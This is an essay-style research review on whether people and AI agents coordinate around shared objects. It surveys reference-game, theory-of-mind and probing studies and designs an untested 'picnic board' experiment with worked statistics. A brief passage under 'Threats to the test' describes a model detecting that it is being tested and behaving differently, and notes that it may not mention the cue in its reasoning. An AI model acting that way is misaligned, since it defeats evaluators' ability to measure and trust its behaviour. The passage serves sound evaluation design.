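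The worker's silence made its mistakes hard for human partners to catch. In a second study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the worker had placed the right piece. They couldn't tell from the worker's original messages, and they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and an expression of doubt only on the turns where the worker was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. Expressions of doubt based on the model's entropy were much less useful, because entropy only weakly predicted its mistakes.

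Poelitz and colleagues don't give a matching figure for how often human workers asked, but they note that the human helpers also made few attempts to correct or clarify anything. The nearest comparison is a 2025 analysis by Omar Shaikh and others, cited by Zeng and colleagues, of logged conversations between people and language models. It found that models took steps to establish understanding far less often than people did, and that early failures predicted later trouble.

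In the basket experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions. Its prompt suggested confirming when necessary, but as matcher it confirmed almost constantly, even asking about a rabbit's feet when its partner could have meant only one basket. Human matchers mostly typed "done" or "got it". Neither GPT-5.2 nor the model that asked too little matched its questions to what its partner needed, so the number of questions is a poor measure. A better one compares how often a model asks when its partner's words fit several things with how often it asks when they fit only one.

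### Spelling out the rules

People can usually interpret vague requests because they expect each other to be cooperative. The philosopher Paul Grice described this expectation in four maxims: give enough information but not too much (quantity), say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

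Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, built these maxims into an agent run by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A human player wanted a particular gem in a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems, and the agent acted on instructions such as "Can you pass me the red keys?" There were three red keys, and two red doors stood between the player and the gem. With the maxims in its prompt, the agent inferred that the player needed two keys and fetched the nearest two. Without the maxims, it fetched one.

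Over 55 instructions, 35 of them unclear in some way, the agent with the maxims chose the correct actions 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the agent without them. The agent with the maxims also gave replies that were just over half as long. It filled in the gap when an instruction was incomplete, and offered the player options when one was ambiguous, impossible or irrelevant.

Fetching two keys makes sense only if the keys and doors are there for the player to use, so the agent's behavior has the right form. But nearly all of that behavior came from the prompt, which defined the maxims, told the agent what to do when an instruction broke one, and gave fourteen worked examples. Both versions also had instructions to consider the human's intentions. The researchers wrote the requests in advance and the first author scored the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would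 have done with a live partner who wanted a gem. The result is about what a model can do once somebody has made the assumptions explicit, and the lower score came from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

There are signs that training can make the same behaviour tacit. Zeng and colleagues describe 2025 work by Hua and others in which extra training led models to shorten their messages by up to 26% in a reference game. Jones and colleagues mention another project in which a model developed short names with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and brevity. Samiei reports a talk by Ashton Anderson about "tandem training", in which a strong model and a weaker one alternate steps in a single piece of reasoning. The strong model succeeds only if the weaker one can continue from where it stopped, and it learned to drop jargon that the weaker model couldn't follow.

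A habit acquired through this kind of training would be tacit in a way that a prompted one isn't. People also learned to allow for their listeners, mostly as children and with a lot of correction. The habit is no worse for coming from training, as long as the model's wording then varies with what its partner can follow. A model that became plainer with everyone would have learned only a style. The ordinary models released by 2026 don't seem to have had enough of this training, judging by how GPT-5.5 behaved with the baskets and the puzzle.

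### Knowing what somebody believes

Psychologists have long tested theory of mind with stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Language models can answer many questions of this kind, but the story and its variations appear so often in human writing that the models may be mostly recalling the answers. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, distinguishes having theory of mind from using it to interact with others, and notes that models' scores have depended heavily on how researchers worded the prompt.

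*SimpleToM*, a 2024 paper by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tested separately whether models can infer what a person knows and whether they can predict what that person will do. In one story, Mary picks up a tin of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, unable to see that the crisps are mouldy. Models had to say whether she knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. The second answer follows from the first, because someone who doesn't know about the mould has no reason to report it. Most of the models tested were reliable on what people knew but much less reliable on what they would do. GPT-4o predicted people's actions correctly in 49.5% of cases, about the same as random guessing. When the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer and prompted it to think about what the person knew, its accuracy rose to 93.5%.

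The 49.5% result dates from 2024, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which may give them the same reminder without any help. Still, it isn't clear that the gap between stating something and using it has closed in live tasks. GPT-5.5 could say that it was unsure which piece the helper meant, but it usually placed a piece anyway. Although it was told to be concise but informative, it sent its partner hundreds of words per round about baskets they had already matched.

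Many people who work on the story tests are dissatisfied with them. According to the preface to *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind and AI, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests. He held that an individual's theory of mind should carry over from one context to another. A model would fail by that standard if it passed the Sally test but wrote "row 7" to someone whose phone shows no row numbers.

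The same-entities condition requires the agent to treat the mouldy tin as something Mary can pick up and find out about, but not to have a correct view of what she believes. Anyone who says that Mary doesn't know about the mould has already placed her in a world with the tin in it. But Mary is a character in a story, and a reader of *Othello* can follow what Othello believes about the handkerchief without thinking he could find the reader's own handkerchief. To meet the condition, the agent has to treat the person it is working with as able to act on and find out about the things they are working on.

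### Reading the model's internal states

If a model's behaviour doesn't show whether it is copying, its internal activity might, but philosophers disagree about whether beliefs are found there. Ward explains that *dispositionalists* think believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways, while *representationalists* think it requires an internal state that represents what one believes.

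Researchers usually look for such states with a *probe*. They record the model's activations, a long list of numbers *h*, while it processes a story, then train a simple classifier to predict from *h* whether, say, Mary knows about the mould. A linear probe computes **w** · *h* + *b*, with the weights **w** and the constant *b* learned from many labelled stories, and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero. If the probe predicts well on new stories, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

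Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang reported in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) that they could use probes to read, from the activations of fairly small language models, both whether a statement was true in a story and whether a character in the story believed it. When they altered the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance on questions about beliefs changed markedly.

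The second step matters more because a probe alone may pick up something incidental, such as whether the story contains the word "sees". The same doubt applies to the classifier that read a partner's skill in the Overcooked experiments. Researchers have to alter the internal state to find out whether the model uses it, as with a state that seems to represent the budget's position. Here, altering the state changed the answers, so it is less likely that the model was only repeating remembered answers. The model could still be copying in a broader sense, because it might need an internal record of who has seen what to continue human stories well.

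The answer also depends on how one measures a model's confidence. Poelitz and colleagues compared the probabilities their models stated with the probability that a model's own output gave to the piece it chose. Judged by its output probabilities, the model was 97% confident on average, although it was right only 53% of the time. The probabilities it stated were considerably closer to its actual accuracy. Someone who looked only at the output probabilities would have concluded that the model had no sense of its own uncertainty. A dispositionalist would prefer the measure that better predicts what the model does next, which favours the output probabilities, since the model mostly placed a piece without asking.

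None of this work has yet tested the tacit assumption itself. The probes found states about characters in stories, and the models then answered direct questions about what those characters believed. In an editing agent, the corresponding state would be about the writer, and it would have to affect how the agent refers to the budget when nobody has asked what she can see. Suppose researchers found a state that tracked whether her screen showed row numbers, and switched it while she was working at her desk. If the agent stopped writing "row 7" and began to write "the travel costs", it would have been relying on that state to choose words she could use.

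## How could both conditions be tested in one collaboration?

No published experiment appears to test both of Knudsen's conditions with a person and an AI system. The human-AI interface in *Constituting What Counts* is a conceptual proposal. The closest experiment is the puzzle task in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. In that task, 40 people each worked with GPT-4.1, half as helpers and half as workers.

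Pairs whose helper could see the worker's progress completed more puzzles correctly. Two smaller findings are more relevant to sharing a world. GPT-4.1 had to give the software a piece's number to move it, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Some people then started using the numbers too, and one wrote "put ID0 on 0,0". Another person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. In these examples, GPT-4.1 influenced how people referred to the pieces, but it didn't keep up a change that a person had asked for.

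But nobody in the experiment worked with a recorded partner, and each piece had only one use, to fill its place in the pattern. An experiment on both conditions would need recordings and objects that people can use in more than one way. The proposed design below includes both, but nobody has run it.

### A picnic on a shared board

A person and an AI agent lay out a picnic on a board they can both see. The pieces include a blanket, a cake, an umbrella, a camping stove and some saucepans. The person and the agent also each have a tray of pieces that the other can't see. One is the *participant*, whose choices the researchers score, and the other is the *partner*.

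The familiar use of a saucepan is to go on the stove. For the invented use, a program secretly gives the partner one of four randomly chosen odd jobs for saucepans: holding down the blanket, covering the cake, propping up the umbrella or marking an ants' nest. The partner doesn't invent the use, but it is still new to the participant, and the partner may not explain it in words.

In each of three practice rounds, the participant places a pan, and the partner answers by choosing one of twelve ready-made picnics and placing a pan in it. The choice of picnic matters because a single move can be ambiguous. A pan on the corner of the blanket might be holding the blanket down, guarding the cake next to it or marking the ants underneath. If the participant then puts a pan beside the cake, a helpful partner can choose a picnic in which the cake is far from the blanket.

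In the decisive trial, the participant gets a new picnic with all four odd jobs still to do, a kettle already on the stove, and one pan. The placement is correct if the pan does the partner's job. When the researchers test the familiar use instead, the partner puts pans on the stove during practice, and the stove is free at the end.

A replayed partner's choices come from an earlier session with somebody else. Each recorded move takes place in its own picnic, set up in advance, so nothing the participant does can make the move outdated. The move only clears up another person's misunderstanding.

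| What the researchers vary | What it bears on | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Live or replayed partner | Whether the partner's conduct responds to the participant's | The participant does better with the live partner |
| Familiar or invented use | Whether the participant's conduct responds to the partner's, and whether conventions alone explain success | The participant uses the pan as the partner does, even for an odd job |
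| Pan visible to both or only to the participant | Whether the participant assumes that the partner can intend the pan | The participant mentions a hidden pan before leaving a job to the partner |

Researchers would run both comparisons first with a person as the participant and an AI agent as the partner, then with the roles swapped. In the first arrangement, the recording tests whether the AI responds to the human, and the odd job tests whether the human responds to the AI. In the second, each comparison tests the reverse. Finding no difference between live and replayed partners wouldn't prove that the live partner had failed to adjust, because the participant may not have used the adjustments.

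The odd jobs also distinguish Knudsen's view from the conventionalists', as the word "onion" did in the grant proposal. On Okrent's view, two parties who both know what pans are for should do well with the stove, but should have little to guide them when they find a pan on an ants' nest. On Knudsen's view, nothing in principle prevents them from doing well with an odd job too.

### The hidden pan

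In a well-known psychology experiment called the *director task*, only one party can see some of the objects. A director gives a participant instructions from the far side of a set of slots, some of which have backs that block the director's view. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an episode from the version that Keysar and colleagues published in 2000. The director asked the participant to move the tape, meaning a cassette they could both see. The participant looked first at a roll of sticky tape in a slot hidden from the director, and reached for it.

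The same thing could happen at the picnic if the partner asked for "the big pan" and the biggest one was in the participant's own tray. Reaching for that pan would be a mistake but, as with "the small bone", it wouldn't count against the same-entities condition, because the partner could also intend the hidden pan if somebody mentioned it.

A better measure is what the participant does when only the partner can finish a job. Suppose the umbrella needs propping up on the far side of the board, which only the partner can reach. If a suitable pan is on the board, the participant can leave the job to the partner. If the only suitable pan is in the participant's tray, the participant has to mention it or put it out first. That makes sense only if the partner can find the pan and use it. This measure fits well with Knudsen's definition of symmetric sharing, which replaces "intending the same entities"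 with "comporting himself towards the same entities".

Language models tend to describe everything they are doing, so an agent might mention the pan out of habit. To check for this, the researchers can replace the partner in some rounds with a wind that blows pieces about at fixed intervals, and leave the message box open. A person might weigh things down against the wind, but she wouldn't tell it about a saucepan. If an agent mentions its hidden pan to the wind as often as to the partner, it is doing so out of habit. Mentioning pans that both sides can already see would be another sign of this.

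Asking the participant at the start which pans the partner can see could change the behaviour the question is supposed to explain. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a question of this kind in a director task with three blocks, to separate models that can't work out the director's view from models that know it and don't use it.

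In Guo and colleagues' scenes, a director who can't see the largest block asks the model to move "the largest block". Without a question about the director's view, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, all six chose it 12 to 88 percentage points more often, although they mostly answered that question correctly. Asking how many blocks were on the table had a much smaller effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that the question about the director's view leads the model to read "the largest block" from its own point of view. In an earlier design they cite, a similar question had the opposite effect, raising correct moves from 12% to 59%. The question may also mislead the strongest systems less, since GPT-6 Astra, which they tested only with the question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

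They could almost eliminate the combination of a right answer and a wrong move by stating in the prompt that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones. That is a sensible fix for a benchmark, but it would defeat the purpose of the picnic test, because an agent that had read the assumption would no longer need to make it tacitly. The picnic prompt should therefore describe the trays but not what follows from them, and researchers should ask any questions about the partner's view only at the end.

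### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred people each complete one decisive trial with an odd job. A hundred work with a live AI agent, and the other hundred each get a different recording of the agent from earlier sessions.

| Partner | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Live agent | 84 | 100 |
| Replayed agent | 61 | 100 |

The difference is 23 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

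√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or about 6.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 11 to about 35 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, though the real effect could be half as large as it looks.

The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent, which is why each pair has only one decisive trial. If ten pairs in each group had ten trials each, a pair that understood the odd job would tend to get all its trials right, so the later ones would add little information. With a correlation of 0.3 between two trials from the same pair, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. The interval would then run from roughly 0 to 46, so the same 84% and 61% would be weak evidence. Reusing one recording for many people would cause a similar problem.

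Even the 61 is informative. Consider someone who has never seen the partner but has opinions about what a spare pan is good for. She might choose the blanket with probability *q*<sub>1</sub>, the cake with *q*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The program picked the partner's job at random, so her chance of being right is

¼*q*<sub>1</sub> + ¼*q*<sub>2</sub> + ¼*q*<sub>3</sub> + ¼*q*<sub>4</sub> = ¼

whatever her opinions are. The people who faced a recording were right far more often than one time in four, so where they put the pan depended on what the agent had done with pans. This is good evidence of responsiveness from human to AI, even though the agent they were responding to was no longer there.

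The extra 23 points come from the live agent adapting its demonstrations to the person. They are evidence that the AI responds to the human, because where the agent chose to show a pan depended on where the person had put hers. This is a limited form of uptake, which a chess program also shows. People may also have found the recording odd and stopped trying, so both groups should get the same description of their partner, and the researchers should check whether the group with the recording spent less time on their moves.

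None of this tests the same-entities condition. The pans were in full view of both groups, and what the agent could see or find out about stayed the same. A person could score well by treating the agent's moves like a weather vane, as a reliable sign of where pans go. The agent could pick its demonstrations from a list of common mistakes without assuming that the person can intend a pan. If both did so, the results could still be 84 and 61. The researchers would need further pairs, with hidden pans and the wind, to find out.

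The example also supports conclusions only about groups, not about any particular pair. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, describes someone who hits the bullseye with their first ever dart and misses with the next two. We wouldn't credit the player with skill. Some of the 84 correct placements will also be lucky, and a single trial can't show which.

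### What the possible results would mean

The table describes clean patterns, with each side taking its turn as participant. Real results would be messier.

| Outcome | Odd job for the pan | Live or replayed partner | Hidden pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions met on both sides | Each side takes up the other's use | Participants do better with a live partner in both directions | Each side mentions it to the partner but not to the wind |
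| Only the responsiveness condition met | Each side takes up the other's use | Participants do better with a live partner in both directions | Neither side treats the partner differently from the wind |
| Only the same-entities condition met | Neither side takes up the other's use | No difference | Each side mentions it to the partner but not to the wind |
| Both conditions met on the person's side only | The person takes up the agent's use, but the agent ignores hers | Little difference, because the agent neither adjusts nor uses her adjustments | Only the person mentions it to the partner in particular |
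| Success through convention alone | Neither side takes up the other's use, but both do well with the stove | No difference | Neither side treats the partner differently from the wind |

The second row is the hardest to establish, because a participant who says nothing about a hidden pan may just have forgotten that the partner can't see it. The third row is more likely than it sounds, since two people who share a kitchen and ignore each other's habits fit it fairly well. In the first row, the AI's behaviour counts as evidence of an assumption only if the AI can have intentions.

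A pair that always puts the pan on the stove looks well coordinated, even if both are only following convention. The matching pointers that Li and colleagues measured could be misread in the same way, since people and agents placed the same cues without ever interacting. Researchers therefore need to know how well a pair would do if neither side took any account of the other.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates an exact baseline of a related kind for the card game Hanabi. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and learn about their own from hints. If the hints and the visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them could be played successfully, a player relying only on the hints' literal content should expect the card to fail five times in eight. The "convention gap" is the predicted failure rate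 minus the actual one. In games between people it was about 26 percentage points, which means that players' choices of what to hint carried information beyond the hints' literal content.

A gap doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, as Fukushima and colleagues point out, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap. It doesn't favour Knudsen either, because the human games came from a website whose community publishes a system for reading hints. Two strangers who had studied the system could do well the first time they met. The picnic's baseline of one in four is stricter in this respect, because participants couldn't have learned from a published system which odd job the program had picked.

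### Threats to the test

People may compensate for a weak agent. They seem to have planned around the AI's goal in Yu and colleagues' grid game, and those who started writing "ID0" made GPT-4.1's job easier. One control is to measure what each person can do alone. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a game alone and with four types of agent, so that the agents can be compared against each person's own baseline.

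That would take account of differences in skill, but someone may make an effort for a struggling partner that she never makes alone. The picnic offers a more direct control, in which the agent is the participant and its partner is a recorded person, who can't compensate for anything the agent does. If the agent still puts the pan where she would have wanted it, it has taken up her use of the pan without her help. The recording should come from a session with another person, since she might have simplified her moves for an AI.

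A model may also have memorised the materials. The director task is decades old, and descriptions of it are probably in the training data of every large model. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by using a program to generate new four-by-four grids, varying whether the director's description also fits a hidden object. A program should generate the picnics too. A model could still recognise the kind of puzzle, though, and it may have learned that the right answer is usually the object both parties can see. The odd jobs are safer because the answer depends on a random choice made just before the session.

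A scripted agent could pass the decisive trial nearly every time. A programmer who knew the design could write a short program that records where the partner's pans go, finds which of the four jobs fits them all, and does that job. A few more lines would make it mention hidden pans to partners and not to winds. Scripts can also work well with real people. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played Hanabi with three rule-based agents from a 2017 study. On a literal reading of the hints, the cards people played were about equally risky with each agent, but 34% of plays failed with an agent that gave hints without reasoning about intent, and as few as 14% failed with one that did.

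The researchers should therefore write the best script they can and run it as a control. Where the script does as well as the language model, they have no evidence of anything a script can't do. They can then add situations that the script's author didn't foresee. Suppose the pan is holding down the blanket and somebody wants soup. The agent might replace the pan with a stone, or just take the pan if the wind has dropped. Either way, it would be treating the pan as both a weight and a pan, much as the chess players' rook was still a salt shaker. Because the author could add rules for soup and stones afterwards, the comparison is fair only if the script stays fixed and the situations are new to both the script and the model.

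A model that detects a test might behave differently, for example by being more careful than in ordinary work or by guessing what the researchers hope to find. To reduce this risk, the decisive trial should come in the middle of a longer job and look like the rest of it. The researchers can also give the same trial to fresh copies of the model, with and without a line in the prompt that calls the trial a test. A difference in behaviour would show that the label matters. If they find no difference, the model may have ignored the label, or it may have recognised the test both times.

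A model's written reasoning, when available, may help here. Guo and colleagues examined the reasoning of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B. When the model was asked about the director's view first, 39% of its traces settled on the largest block in its own view, compared with 12% otherwise. Researchers could similarly search traces for remarks about being tested, but a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

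People also behave differently when they suspect a trick, such as a recording. Yun and colleagues interviewed users of their chatbot Day in three stages. The users first reread their own conversations, then read extracts from other people's, and only then learned how Day worked. A similar interview after the picnic would let people say "it kept answering the wrong question" before anyone mentioned recordings. Their answers would still be a poor guide to what they had tacitly assumed during the task.

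The conventionalist can reply that even odd jobs depend on general conventions, for instance that someone who keeps making the same move may be showing you something. No control could remove these conventions, because someone who had none of them couldn't take part in the experiment. But the conventions are the same for every pair and only the partner's conduct differs, so they can't explain why a participant puts the pan on the blanket after working with one partner and over the cake after working with another.

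The four jobs also allow a test that could support the conventionalist. Using a pan to mark an ants' nest depends on a convention, since a hat or a flag would work as well and any mark works only if others recognise it, whereas using a pan to hold down a blanket depends on its weight. If participants quickly learned to use pans as marks but failed to learn to use them as weights, shared conventions would explain their success better than Knudsen's account does. If they learned both equally well, the conventionalist could explain the result only by broadening "convention" to include physical properties such as weight.

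### What no behavioural result could settle

Even an agent that passed every version of the test might not intend the pan. In Bridewell's example, someone who believes a toaster is plugged in and follows the usual steps will be surprised if the bread comes out untoasted. A programmer could build that connection between belief, expectation and surprise into a machine. Bridewell thinks it would be premature to say the machine therefore has beliefs, because a belief also comes with a degree of conviction, affects a person's mood and supports other beliefs. He recommends testing many such features instead of one. He is writing mostly about intentions in the sense of plans, but his advice applies equally well to being directed at a pan.

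Even a long list of tests wouldn't satisfy Haugeland's followers, who want to know whether anything is at stake for the agent. The researchers could make the agent lose points when the blanket blows away, and it might then guard the pan more carefully. But they would have given it one more goal from outside, and the two sides would still disagree about whether the agent cares about that goal.

The picnic also couldn't show that human experience as such presupposes a shared world. The human participant's score alone couldn't even show that she intends the pan. Nobody doubts that she does, because we know that she cooks, gets hungry and minds when the blanket blows away. We don't know any such things about the agent, so we can reasonably draw different conclusions about the two from identical scores on the board.
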